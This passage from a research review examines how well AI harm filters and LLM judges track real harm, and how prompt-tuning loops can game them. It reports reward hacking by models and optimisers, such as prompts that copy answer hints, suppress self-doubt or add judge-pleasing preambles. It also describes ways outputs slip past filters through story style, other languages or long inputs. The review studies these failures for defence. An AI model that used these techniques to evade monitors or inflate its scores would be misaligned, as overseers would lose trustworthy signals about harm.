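
Under further assumptions about scores and the effort that improvement and manipulation take, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh show that a firm that anticipates these responses sets a stricter threshold. They show that more people then improve, provided that improving doesn't take too much effort. But the stricter threshold also forces more people to manipulate their scores even though they were already qualified. With an output filter, more deployers would have to reword replies that were already harmless.

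A strict test is most useful when people can pass it only by improving. In *PAC Learning with Improvements*, Attias, Blum and colleagues (2025) consider a job that requires a skill level of at least θ, and applicants who can raise their skill by up to *r*. Any cut-off between θ and θ + *r* makes no errors, because everyone who passes can do the job and everyone who can do the job can pass with some effort.

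They also show that a tiny error can do a lot of damage. In one constructed case, a rule wrongly accepts a single point on a line, and the training data almost certainly doesn't include that point. Half of the applicants can move anywhere, and in the worst case they all move to that point, so the rule is wrong about half of the population. Similarly, a filter's blind spot might hardly matter for the original generator's outputs but matter a great deal once deployers revise their products, if the revisions move outputs into it.

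### A series of tests

When there is only one test, and gaming raises the score as much as improvement does but costs less, nobody has a reason to improve. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) examines whether a series of tests, each harder and better rewarded than the one before, can solve this problem. People who pass move up a level, and people who fail move down. Skill carries over to the next test, apart from what people forget, but anyone who gamed the last test has to game the next one too.

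This lowers the effective effort of improving. If people keep a fraction γ of their skill from one round to the next, and value a reward in the next round at a fraction β of the same reward now, a unit of improvement that takes effort *c* effectively takes (1 − βγ)*c*. With both fractions at 0.8, that is 36% of the original effort. A well-designed ladder can then make improvement worthwhile even when it takes more than twice as much effort as gaming. If gaming takes less than the reduced effort, no ladder works. The design is also fragile. In one simulation, a designer who overestimated retention by 10% set the levels too high, and gaming had completely replaced improvement by the end.

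*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) found in another simulation that a little honest effort can make the tests less accurate, because agents that mostly gamed but occasionally improved reached more levels at which they could cheat.

A ladder of repeated checks favours improvement only if old tricks stop working at each new check, as might happen after a filter update or with a human reviewer. Against a fixed filter, a trick such as a gentler tone keeps working with no further effort. If gaming carries over from one check to the next as well as improvement does, both become easier to the same degree, and gaming still takes less effort.

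### Tuning without a deliberate agent

In these models, the agent knows its options and what each would require. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the agent optimises perfectly and that the evaluator knows how each kind of effort changes each feature. Real deployers rarely know what a filter rewards, and the filter's provider can't see how much work a revision took. Deployers try changes and keep the ones that lower the block rate.

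Such a search can produce more gaming than real improvement simply because there are more ways to game the filter. Suppose a program tries 100 random prompt edits, of which ten only soften the wording, two remove harm, and the rest do nothing. If six of the ten and both of the two lower the block rate, three quarters of the successful edits are gaming. This can happen even if nobody compared the effort each kind of edit takes or knew which edits were gaming. In reward hacking, a system earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems (2026)* likewise concludes from earlier research on this that the gap between score and quality comes from the measure and doesn't depend on intent.

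Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, models training as a kind of natural selection, in which behaviours that earn more than the average become more common. At first, cheating earns the full reward of 1. A monitor then begins to withhold the reward from any cheating it detects. Suppose it detects 90% of open cheating and 20% of concealed cheating, and that concealment reduces the payoff by 0.1. Ignoring any deduction for cheating itself, open cheating now earns 0.1 on average and concealed cheating earns 0.7. If the effort of honest work reduces its payoff by 0.2, honest work earns 0.8 on a task the model is certain to solve, so the penalty makes honesty the best strategy there. Once the chance that the task is solvable falls below 87.5%, concealed cheating earns more.

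A chatbot that doesn't know the right dose faces something like an unsolvable task. If the deployer penalises both blocks and refusals, a gently worded wrong dose may score higher than any honest reply. One of Hochberg's remedies is to reward a model for reporting that it can't do the task. For the pharmacy, that would mean counting a referral to the pharmacist as a success. Hochberg's model also predicts that concealed cheating may be rare at first when a deployer retrains on a filter's verdicts, so early results can look better than later ones. Nobody has yet tested the payoff conditions in Hochberg's model on language model training.

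*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) is more pessimistic. It treats a system as if it pursued a mixture of the evaluation and the true goal, and proves that the system puts too little effort into qualities the evaluation leaves out. But it assumes that each quality needs its own separate effort, whereas in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model one activity can raise several features, which is why studying can beat cheating. If correcting a dose also makes a reply sound calmer, a filter can reward the correction without checking doses.

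Deployers also have reasons besides the filter to remove harm, including their reputation and legal duties. In the example with disclaimers, suppose these reasons add *v* points to the value of an hour of removal. With a weight of 3/4 on substance, rephrasing and disclaimers are each worth 3 and removal is worth 2.5 + *v*, so removal is the best use of the hour once *v* is more than 0.5. If the filter scored only wording, *v* would have to be more than 2. A moderate concern for reputation may therefore be enough to favor removal under the first filter but not the second.

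Hochberg cites some evidence that concern for reputation has a limited effect. When researchers scored 16 AI companies on their voluntary safety commitments, based on what the companies had disclosed, the average score was about half the possible points. Such motives also work only if the deployer knows about the harm. The developer who made the pharmacy's chatbot gentler had as much reason to fear a lawsuit as the one who added the dosing table, but thought the tone was the problem.

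## Tests of how closely filter verdicts follow harm

Researchers can test whether a filter responds to harm, or only to wording that tends to accompany it, by rewording a harmful text without changing the harm and checking whether the verdict changes. They have run such tests on many of the filters that deployers use. Rewording hardly affects some filters, but others miss several times as much harm when the style, language or length changes.

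### How current filters decide

Most downloadable filters are guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian. These are language models fine-tuned on prompts and replies labelled safe or unsafe. A guard model reads a conversation and writes a verdict. Its risk score comes from the probabilities it gives to the words "safe" and "unsafe" (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*). If "unsafe" gets 0.6 and "safe" gets 0.2, the score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. Qwen3Guard also has a label for controversial text, which its strict mode treats as unsafe and its loose mode treats as safe (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*).

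A general language model can do the same job if someone gives it a written policy. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard for this purpose, and users write the policy into its system prompt (*Reasoned Safety Alignment*, 2025). Changing the rules then takes no new training data, but the model may not apply them as the deployer meant. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that one model reported different rates of harm when its instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), models received a moderation policy with examples and judged random social media posts. Human annotators flagged 2.4% of the posts, Gemini 3.5 flagged under 6%, and Gemma 3 flagged up to 55%.

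A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the generator's activations, not the text itself. Activations are the numbers that the generator computes internally as it processes each piece of text. Because the generator computes them anyway, a probe adds almost no computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind used examples labelled by security experts to train probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

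*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a guard model. The final score for those exchanges is a weighted average of the probe's score and the guard model's. The training data are conversations that a language model generated from written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. During a month's trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. The false alarms can't exceed that share, but the figure doesn't show how much harm the system missed.

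Developers and independent testers report high accuracy for the better filters. In the table, the Iris figures come from *Iris Content Guard* (2026), and the last two rows come from Google DeepMind. The figures for Llama Guard and for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model used as a filter, come from *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

| Filter | Tested on | Harmful text caught | Harmless text flagged |
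|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard (guard model) | Replies | 93% | 5% |
| Llama Guard (guard model) | Prompts | 96% | 6% |
| o3 (general model) | Prompts | 99% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | Cybersecurity prompts | 91% | 14% |
| Google's chosen probe | Cybersecurity prompts | 91% | 7% |

The tests differ too much to rank the filters by comparing rows. In the last four tests, the harmless prompts are designed to resemble harmful ones. On ordinary prompts, both of Google's filters raised false alarms less than 1% of the time.

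Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, compared 33 filters from 17 developers on equal terms. The best caught 93% to 96% of harmful text with few false alarms, and specialised filters did as well as the best general models. But the 1,300 exchanges used to test output filters leave out borderline cases, and a single model wrote all the replies. The team also didn't check whether harmful claims, such as the lethal dose of cough syrup, were factually correct, and they say that auditing facts is not a filter's task. A filter could therefore achieve high recall on this test by recognising dangerous subjects, even if it couldn't tell the right dose of paracetamol from twice that amount.

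### Changing the words and keeping the harm

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested whether guard models change their verdicts when a reply is paraphrased. They took replies to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about hateful language, had a small language model reword them, and scored every version with six guard models. Of the replies that a guard model had confidently rated unsafe, 36% to 75% had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe, compared with at most 0.8% for changes from confidently safe to unsafe.

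A change of verdict doesn't show which verdict was right, and some of those blocks were probably false alarms. For example, one guard model rated the refusal "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" as unsafe. The confidently unsafe group also seems to have been small (a rate of 35.71% matches 5 replies out of 14). The same model wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept their meaning.

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to give all versions of a reply the same score. This cut the average rate of changed verdicts by 45% to 81%, and accuracy on a separate benchmark rose slightly for five of the six models. Using the plain average of the versions' scores as the shared score also made the models more consistent, but partly by shifting all scores towards "safe", and accuracy fell. Even with the better way of setting the score, the larger versions of Llama Guard and Granite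 Guardian changed more of their confident "safe" verdicts than before on styles absent from the training, such as legal jargon.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence that the harm stayed the same. They had a language model rewrite each of 100 replies, half of them harmful, as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A human annotator who hadn't seen the original labels gave the rewritten replies the same labels at least 99% of the time. The filters' verdicts changed little on the lists but a lot on the stories.

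| Filter | Harmful replies missed, original | Harmful replies missed, as stories |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% |

There were 50 harmful replies, so the largest increase, 24 percentage points, amounts to 12 replies. Llama Guard 3 missed no more harm than before, but its false alarm rate rose from 12% to 18%. Nobody designed the story style to fool a filter, and a deployer could ask for something similar just to make a chatbot friendlier.

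Rewriting a reply can always change its content slightly, so Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, left 600 replies unchanged and added a short fixed text before or after each one. They also had most of the filters score the same reply several times to measure how often verdicts change by chance. Additions that affected only the tone reversed 2.1% of the correct verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model, 1.7% of those of Llama Guard 4, and at most 0.6% of those of the other language models. Additions that also made a claim reversed about three times as many verdicts in the two weaker filters, but the verdicts of gpt-oss-safeguard changed no more often than by chance.

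A filter can be almost unaffected by tone, but this depends a lot on how its policy is written. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a shorter policy that told it to grade only the harmful content, its largest error fell from 20% to under 2%. The original policy had also told it to grade content and not tone.

Language makes a larger difference for some filters. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) tests its own guard model for replies on 1,709 conversations, each in 17 languages. The model missed 4.6% of harmful replies in English and 22.2% in Hindi. In *OpenGuardrails* (2025), Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 66 in English and 47 in Arabic, while a mid-sized Qwen3Guard scored 79 in both. F1 combines recall with the share of flagged texts that are harmful. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out that guard models' training data in other languages rely heavily on machine translations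 from English, which may be one reason for such gaps.

A filter can learn to flag features that merely accompany harm in its training data. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an early version of HaloGuard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm because the developers had translated only the harmful half of the training data. It confidently flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". Translating the harmless half as well fixed the problem.

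Such shortcuts can go unnoticed if the harmless texts in a test are too easy to tell from harmful ones. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) measured how often probes trained on English prompts scored a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one. In languages with little training data, the probes relied partly on wording. They did well against harmless prompts on unrelated subjects, but when the harmless prompts were worded like harmful ones, the rate dropped by 28 percentage points for one model, compared with 0.3 points in English.

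Length matters most for simple probes. Kramár and colleagues tested theirs on long prompts that were mostly computer code and averaged around 900,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A basic probe missed 14% of short harmful prompts but 99% of long ones, because it averages its score over the whole prompt and a short harmful passage barely affects the result. The probe they finally chose uses the highest-scoring stretch instead, and it missed 3% of the long harmful prompts. Another variant caught all of them but also flagged 82% of the long harmless ones. Chatbot replies are far shorter, so these figures don't carry over to output filters, but they show that a filter can fail almost completely on a kind of text missing from its training data.

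### Text from another generator

Filters also receive new kinds of text whenever a deployer changes models. Liu and colleagues compared nine guard models on replies from ten chat models. The F1 score of Llama Guard 3 ranged from 60 on replies by Llama 2 to 91 on replies by Starling. Part of this difference may come from how often the chat models gave harmful replies rather than from their writing style. F1 falls when harmful replies are rare, even if the filter's error rates stay the same, and Llama 2 refused readily.

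*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used newer generators and far more human labels. The team sent four open models harmful requests, some plainly worded and some disguised, and kept the 6,642 replies that one automated judge had called harmful. Human labellers considered only 1,437 of these harmful. The team then ran four other judges, including Llama Guard 3, on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On average, these judges did only slightly better than chance. For plainly worded requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the replies from Llama 3.1 and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

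The way the team chose the replies probably explains part of this poor result. The first judge had already removed most of the plain refusals, which every judge gets right, and left many replies that sound harmful but aren't. When all the other judges were wrong about a reply, the remaining one usually was too. Tuning to a filter also selects texts with a classifier, although it keeps the ones that pass, while the audit kept the ones that failed. The audit therefore shows how far accuracy can fall on texts that another classifier has picked out, but it doesn't measure what a filter would miss after tuning.

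### How much a confident score means

A filter is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the verdicts into bands by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of verdicts in its band. If a filter gave every verdict with 95% confidence but only 80% were correct, the error would be 15 percentage points.

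Liu and colleagues found that the nine guard models had average errors of 11 to 28 points on replies. Several models gave most of their verdicts, including many wrong ones, with more than 90% confidence. The results in *Safety-Flag* (2026) are better but still poor. Four guard models had an average error of 13 points on benchmarks that didn't clearly overlap with their training data, compared with about 20 for general language models. The guard models also raised fewer false alarms, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful texts and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

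Overconfidence limits what a deployer can do with a graded score. If nearly all scores lie close to 0 or 1, moving the threshold changes few verdicts, and a stricter setting won't catch a harmful reply that the filter scores as almost certainly safe. Pinneri and Louizos found that training for consistency also reduced calibration error by up to 40%, which suggests that some of the overconfidence came from sensitivity to wording.

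### A test of whole pipelines

Xin and colleagues studied attacks on complete systems, with filters on both the prompt and the reply. Earlier studies had usually tested attacks against a model alone. The team combined ten known attacks with seven models and six filters, using 417 harmful requests. Nearly every attack could be caught by at least one filter, and the researchers concluded that earlier work may have overestimated the danger from such attacks.

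Two filters, PromptGuard and o3, account for most of this success. In a separate test with no attacks, PromptGuard flagged every prompt, harmful or harmless, so its detections don't help tell the two apart. A deployer who ran all six filters together would therefore block everything. The conclusion depends mostly on o3, which flagged 14% of harmless prompts and took about seven seconds per sample. Llama Guard had the best overall accuracy, but it let through 10% to 30% of attempts for many combinations of attack and model.

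The result is weak evidence about outputs that a deployer has tuned to pass. O3 caught most of the attacks by reading the prompt, and many of those prompts were visibly strange. A parent asking a pharmacy's chatbot about paracetamol sends an ordinary prompt, so only the output filter could stop a wrong dose. The attacks had also been developed against models, without regard to the filters. In a small follow-up, Xin and colleagues added passing OpenAI's moderation filter to an automated attack's goal, and the attack's success rate rose from 28% to 88%. Like that attack, a deployer keeps whatever passes, though without searching for harmful replies. The filter's good record came from texts that nobody had selected for passing it.

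### Why a benchmark average is a poor forecast

A filter's recall on a benchmark is an average over the kinds of harm in it. If a share *p*<sub>k</sub> of the harmful texts is of kind *k*, and the filter catches a fraction *r*<sub>k</sub> of that kind, then

benchmark recall = Σ<sub>k</sub> *p*<sub>k</sub>*r*<sub>k</sub>

Tuning the generator changes the shares *p*<sub>k</sub> but not each *r*<sub>k</sub>. Eiras and colleagues measured WildGuard's recall at 98% on the original replies and 88% on stories. On a benchmark in which 5% of the harmful replies are stories, its recall would be 97.5%. If a deployer adopted a narrative style and 80% of the harmful replies became stories, recall would fall to 90%, and the share of harmful replies the filter misses would rise from 2.5% to 10%.

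Benchmarks disagree with one another for this reason. Llama Guard 3 missed 4% of the harmful replies used by Eiras and colleagues and 34.5% of the harmful texts in *Safety-Flag*, which include insults that target social groups without using slurs. Summary scores hide other differences. In *Iris Content Guard*, the filter with the second-best F1 score caught only 48% of harmful replies when its threshold allowed at most 5% false alarms, while Iris caught 93%. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) found that a single overall score concealed the different blind spots of seven filters for Chinese text.

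The share of harmless text matters as well. At the rates that Xin and colleagues measured, Llama Guard's flags are right 94% of the time when half of the texts are harmful. If only 2% were harmful, they would be right about 25% of the time. (Real traffic would contain fewer harmless texts on dangerous subjects, so the true figure would probably be higher.)

Benchmarks are also too small to reveal rare errors. Suppose one harmful reply in 1,000 is of a kind the filter never catches. A benchmark with 300 harmful replies has a 74% chance of containing none of that kind. Now suppose a program tries 200 revisions of a prompt, and each has a 1% chance of changing many of the chatbot's harmful replies to that kind. The chance that at least one does so is 87%. That revision lowers the block rate, so the program is likely to keep it. A flaw that affected 0.1% of harmful replies before tuning could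 then affect most of them.

Many rare errors will never matter in this way. A filter's weakness in Hindi won't help a chatbot that answers only in English to pass, and random mistakes don't help much either. If a filter passes 2% of harmful replies by chance, a revision that got lucky on one batch will do no better on the next. The dangerous errors are consistent ones that ordinary edits, such as a change of tone, can trigger. When Zhou and colleagues had Llama Guard 4 score the altered replies three times each, its verdicts differed on only 0.33% of them, so nearly all of its mistakes were repeatable.

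## Experiments and field reports on revising prompts against a score

Most published searches for better prompts use language models as judges to grade outputs, and only some of these judges grade harm. In a few cases a revised prompt clearly exploited the scoring. Many of the other reported gains and losses are small enough to be due to chance.

### The revision loop

The deployer runs the model with its current prompt on a set of test cases, scores the outputs, rewrites the prompt in response to the failures, and keeps the new version if it scores better. Either a person or a language model can write the revisions. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) describes how a program called GEPA does this with language models. One model performs the task, and another reads a small batch of its outputs with their scores and rewrites the prompt. If the new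 prompt scores better on the same batch, GEPA tests it on a larger set of validation cases. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used language models to write short reflections on the values in a document. An AI agent revised each model's prompt up to about ten times against a judge whose instructions stayed fixed. The agent's edits mostly corrected visible faults, such as summarising a document without discussing its values, or musing at length on harmless text. But the judge agreed with human reviewers on only about 80% of decisions to accept or reject, so an edit could also have raised a prompt's score by fitting the judge's mistakes.

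### Luck and exploited mistakes

A revised prompt can score better by chance. Suppose a deployer tries 100 prompts, each with a true block rate of 5%, and runs each one on 400 test cases. A typical prompt gets 20 blocks, but the measured rates vary by chance, with a standard error of 1.09 percentage points. The lowest of the 100 results will usually be about 10 blocks, or 2.5%. The deployer seems to have halved the block rate, but the chosen prompt is no better than the other 99. This calculation assumes that the prompts' errors are independent. In practice, all the prompts are run on the same cases, so their errors partly coincide and the effect is smaller.

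Fresh test cases expose this kind of luck. On 400 new cases, the winning prompt's block rate would return to about 5%. But a prompt can also score better by exploiting the filter's mistakes, as when the pharmacy's chatbot gets a wrong dose past the filter by using a warmer tone. Fresh cases don't expose that, because the same filter scores them and makes the same mistakes. In this table of invented numbers, only human review distinguishes a prompt that exploits the filter from one that makes the outputs safer.

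| | Block rate on the tuning cases | Block rate on fresh cases | Harmful outputs found by human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Lucky prompt | 2.5% | 5% | 4% |
| Prompt that exploits the filter | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4% |
| Prompt that makes outputs safer | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.6% |

Tasks with known right answers have no judge to exploit, so they show how much luck can inflate a score. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classifying questions and solving school mathematics problems. When the loop chose between prompts using 16 cases, the final prompt scored 13 to 20 points higher on those cases than on questions kept out of the loop. With 256 cases, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The first rewrite often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later revisions improved true accuracy.

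A loop can easily accept harmful revisions under these conditions. If a revision is truly worse by one standard error, it still measures as better about 16% of the time, and the loop then records an average gain of about half a standard error. Hu and Tang tried stricter rules for accepting revisions, but these didn't reliably lead to better final prompts. Scoring the first and latest prompts on 64 cases the loop never used did remove the average bias from the reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

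*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) compares gains from prompt optimization with those expected from chance. In one run, GEPA tested nine prompts on 100 questions and gained 1.3 points, but picking the best of nine equally good prompts would typically show a gain of 2.6 points. In a run on mathematics problems, GEPA tested three prompts and gained 6.0 points. Chance alone would produce a gain above 4.9 points only one time in twenty, and the chosen prompt also gained 4.4 points on a separate test set.

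Luck can also make a program seem to have overlooked a better prompt. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examines 12 searches for prompts that detect toxic text in several languages. The best prompt each search tried looked 2.1 points more accurate than the one it returned. When the team picked the best prompt on half of the test data and compared it with the returned prompt on the other half, the advantage disappeared.

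Abdulkadir's search over safety instructions has the same weakness, since most trials used only 10 prompts of each type and even the full comparison used only 50. With the filter in its mild mode, the classifier flagged 16% of replies to harmless prompts under one combination of instructions and 30% under another. Each rate has a standard error of about 6 points, so the difference may be due to chance.

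*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration of a model exploiting a judge's mistakes. One language model edited essays, and another, the judge, scored them against a rubric and suggested changes. People rated the essays separately. Over repeated edits, the judge's scores rose while the human ratings stagnated or fell. The loop revised essays rather than a prompt, but it shows that a model can learn from feedback alone, without retraining, how to raise a judge's scores.

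A better-informed judge would be harder to exploit. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) tests a defence in which the judge solves the task before reading the answer it has to grade. This made the results worse in both runs on a task the judge couldn't solve. A similar step would probably do little to improve a filter that can't state the right dose of paracetamol.

### Tuning against a judge in a real product

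Wahi, whose theoretical framework compares prompts, selection and weight training, has also run revision loops in production. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of this work, mostly on assistants that review contracts. One model diagnosed the assistant's failures, another drafted a change to its prompt, and a third reviewed the draft. The system kept the change if the assistant's pass rate on the test cases didn't fall.

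In one case, the assistant had to explain why it had flagged a clause, and a judge compared its explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge weighted certain standard terms heavily. The optimiser revised the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the assistant's precision at finding defects didn't change. The earlier revisions had given the optimiser no indication that the judge weighted these terms heavily.

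Some of the explanations that failed before the change may have been good. Wahi reports elsewhere that this kind of judge rejected a correct explanation because it lacked a standard phrase. If so, the preamble would have helped good explanations pass as well as bad ones. Either way, the higher pass rate was not evidence of a better assistant. The size of the rise is also uncertain, because Wahi gives no case count for the two percentages. None of the test suites has a size at which both are possible, so they probably cover different numbers of cases.

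Another revision scored better because of a flaw in the software around a judge. Wahi was tuning the judge's prompt so that its ratings of computer code would match expert ratings on a five-point scale. The optimiser replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote free text that the scoring software couldn't read, and the software silently recorded a 3 for every quality. The experts' ratings were on average closer to 3 than to the judge's original 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the placeholder prompt. A person found the fault on inspection. Fresh test cases wouldn't have revealed it, because the software would have recorded a 3 for any code.

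Scoring correct answers as wrong also did damage. A data fault had labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The assistant correctly flagged the omission, but the scoring counted this as an error, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt. Similarly, if a filter kept blocking correct doses, a loop that revised the prompt to reduce blocks might remove the dosing table.

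The loop also seems to have produced a real improvement. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for tuning and by 10.5 points on 19 cases set aside. Wahi considers this the only result in the report that supports a claim of generalisation. However, 10.5 points on 19 cases is only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case. A language model also judged both groups, so a revision that exploited the judge's mistakes could have raised both pass rates.

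Wahi's report has one author, and nobody else can repeat the work because the systems are private. All the models came from one family, each pass rate came from a single run, and most suites had fewer than 20 cases. Nine of the ten suites concerned legal and commercial documents, and none tested a harm filter. Wahi also warns against inferring how common each failure is from a list of failures that happened to come up. The report is good evidence that an ordinary loop can exploit a judge without instructions to do so, but it provides little evidence of how often a deployer's loop would exploit a filter.

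### Tuning for safety

*Enmo Safety* (Khan and colleagues, 2026), a study at Intel, used a similar loop with a judge that graded harm. The study wrapped chat models in a "harness" of prompts and rules. The harness includes a general safety prompt, keyword rules that add guidance to some requests, and tags that mark outside documents as data. It also replaces some risky replies with a refusal. In each round, a second model read up to eight failures and proposed one change.

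The team then compared the old and new versions on a separate set of cases. They kept a change only if the share of unsafe replies didn't rise, refusals of harmless requests rose by no more than 2 points, and at least one of the two fell. This rule prevents the loop from succeeding by making the model refuse everything. A further check rejected changes with phrases that plainly weaken safety, such as "always comply".

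The loop ran for seven rounds on Claude Haiku 4.5 and accepted two changes, both meant to reduce unnecessary refusals. Unsafe replies on the gate's cases fell from 1.1% to zero. Khan and colleagues then tested the result on 150 other cases and on GPT-5.3-Codex, which the loop had not tuned.

| | Haiku, no harness | Haiku, tuned harness | Codex, no harness | Codex, tuned harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
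| Obeyed instructions hidden in a document | 8.0% | 0.0% | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Complied with harmful requests | 0.0% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 10.7% |
| Unsafe replies to all attack prompts | 1.8% | 1.8% | 8.0% | 13.3% |

The original hand-written harness had already achieved the same figures for resistance to hidden instructions, so the tuning doesn't explain the improvement. Both models complied with harmful requests more often under the tuned harness than under the original. The accepted changes included instructions not to refuse certain kinds of request, and Haiku then wrote political misinformation that it had refused to write without the harness. The gate didn't detect this because it could only catch problems that appeared in its own cases.

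None of these differences was statistically significant. On GPT-5.3-Codex, the tuned harness fixed 4 cases and broke 10. If the harness had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur 18% of the time.

For the second version, the team tested each change on both models and showed permissive instructions only when the keyword rules found nothing suspicious. On new cases, unsafe replies fell from 3.1% without a harness to zero on Haiku, but rose from 4.5% to 5.4% on GPT-5.3-Codex. Again, no difference was significant. Marking outside documents as data, without the rest of the harness, did as well on Haiku and better on GPT-5.3-Codex.

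Khan and colleagues then read the failures and found two faults in their scoring. The judge had counted a summary that mentioned a hidden instruction as obeying it. For harmless requests, they had used a program that looked for refusals in a reply's opening words, and it agreed with the language model judge barely more often than chance. The loop had chosen changes partly based on these mistakes. With a corrected judge, GPT-5.3-Codex obeyed no hidden instructions, with or without the harness. The second version's apparent improvement on that measure, from 18% to 10%, had come largely from the judge's error.

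The team next ran the unchanged second version on 290 cases that no earlier step had used. Unsafe replies fell from 2.8% to 0.5% on Haiku and from 2.3% to 1.9% on GPT-5.3-Codex. Refusals of harmless requests on GPT-5.3-Codex also fell, from 13.3% to 5.3%. These differences weren't significant either, with the smallest *p*-value at 0.09. A redesign that the gate had rejected because of a single Haiku case had the best result on GPT-5.3-Codex, with no unsafe replies, so the team may have dropped a useful change by chance.

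The largest test covered six models and 300 new cases, 225 of them attacks. The judges were newer models that had not been used in the tuning, although they came from the same two companies as the earlier ones.

| | Unsafe without harness | Unsafe with harness | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 1.1 Flash | 12.9% | 7.1% | 0.035 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.2% | 3.6% | 0.036 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.3% | 4.4% | 0.238 |
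| Qwen3.8 27B | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.0% | 0.9% | 0.210 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 4.0% | 4.9% | 0.648 |

The two significant reductions were on the models that were least safe to begin with, which had the most room to improve. But they were the only significant results among 18 tests, and the team didn't correct for running so many. If the harness had no effect and the tests were independent, two or more such results would turn up about 23% of the time. The results are consistent with a modest benefit for weaker models but don't establish one.

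The study shows how hard it is to tell whether a loop has learned to exploit its judge. It doesn't show that this loop did so in the way that Wahi's did. A deployer with a few hundred cases and one run per model could have concluded at different stages that the harness helped, did nothing, or made one model more dangerous. Correcting the judge changed the results about as much as any revision to the harness did.

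### Prompts that state the exploit

Biddulph and Carroll built three tasks with known scoring flaws to see whether optimised prompts would openly state how to exploit those flaws. In the first, half of the exam questions come with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and the score rewards the model for choosing that answer. In the second, users ask about delusional ideas, and the score rewards agreement if notes on a user's past conversations suggest that they trust AI uncritically. In the third, a word puzzle, the model has to list possible flaws in its own solution, but the grader reads the list, so admitting a flaw can lose points.

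They ran GEPA on all three tasks, using Qwen3-30B-A3B to perform them and three more advanced models to write the prompts. For comparison, they trained the Qwen model with reinforcement learning on the same scores and checked whether its written reasoning revealed the exploit.

GEPA's prompts were often blunt. One told the model to copy the letter from any answer tag in the question. A prompt for the word puzzle told it never to "express doubt about your own answer". Biddulph and Carroll mostly used a language model to check whether a text stated the exploit, but two people also checked samples from cases where the model had exploited the scoring. The table gives each person's count out of 15.

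| | Prompts that stated the exploit | Reasoning that stated the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Exam hints | 15 and 15 | 12 and 11 |
| Delusional ideas | 11 and 11 | 1 and 4 |
| Word puzzle | 8 and 7 | 0 and 0 |

About half of the samples came from systems that exploited the flaw less than 60% of the time, and these were less likely to state it. The rates of stating it were higher among prompts that caused frequent exploitation.

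Most of these runs differ from ordinary tuning because the team explicitly asked for exploits. It did so in three of the four versions of the experiment, because the models that wrote the prompts seemed reluctant to suggest them. Without this request, GEPA still found and stated the exploit readily in the exam task, but in each of the other two tasks, only one run produced prompts that led to exploitation more than 60% of the time. In the word puzzle, that run's prompts stated the exploit 32% of the time, compared with 93% when the team had asked for exploits. The reasoning of the trained models stated it 1% of the time. An ordinary loop may therefore exploit its scorer less often than the main results suggest, but when it does, its prompts may also be less likely to state the exploit.

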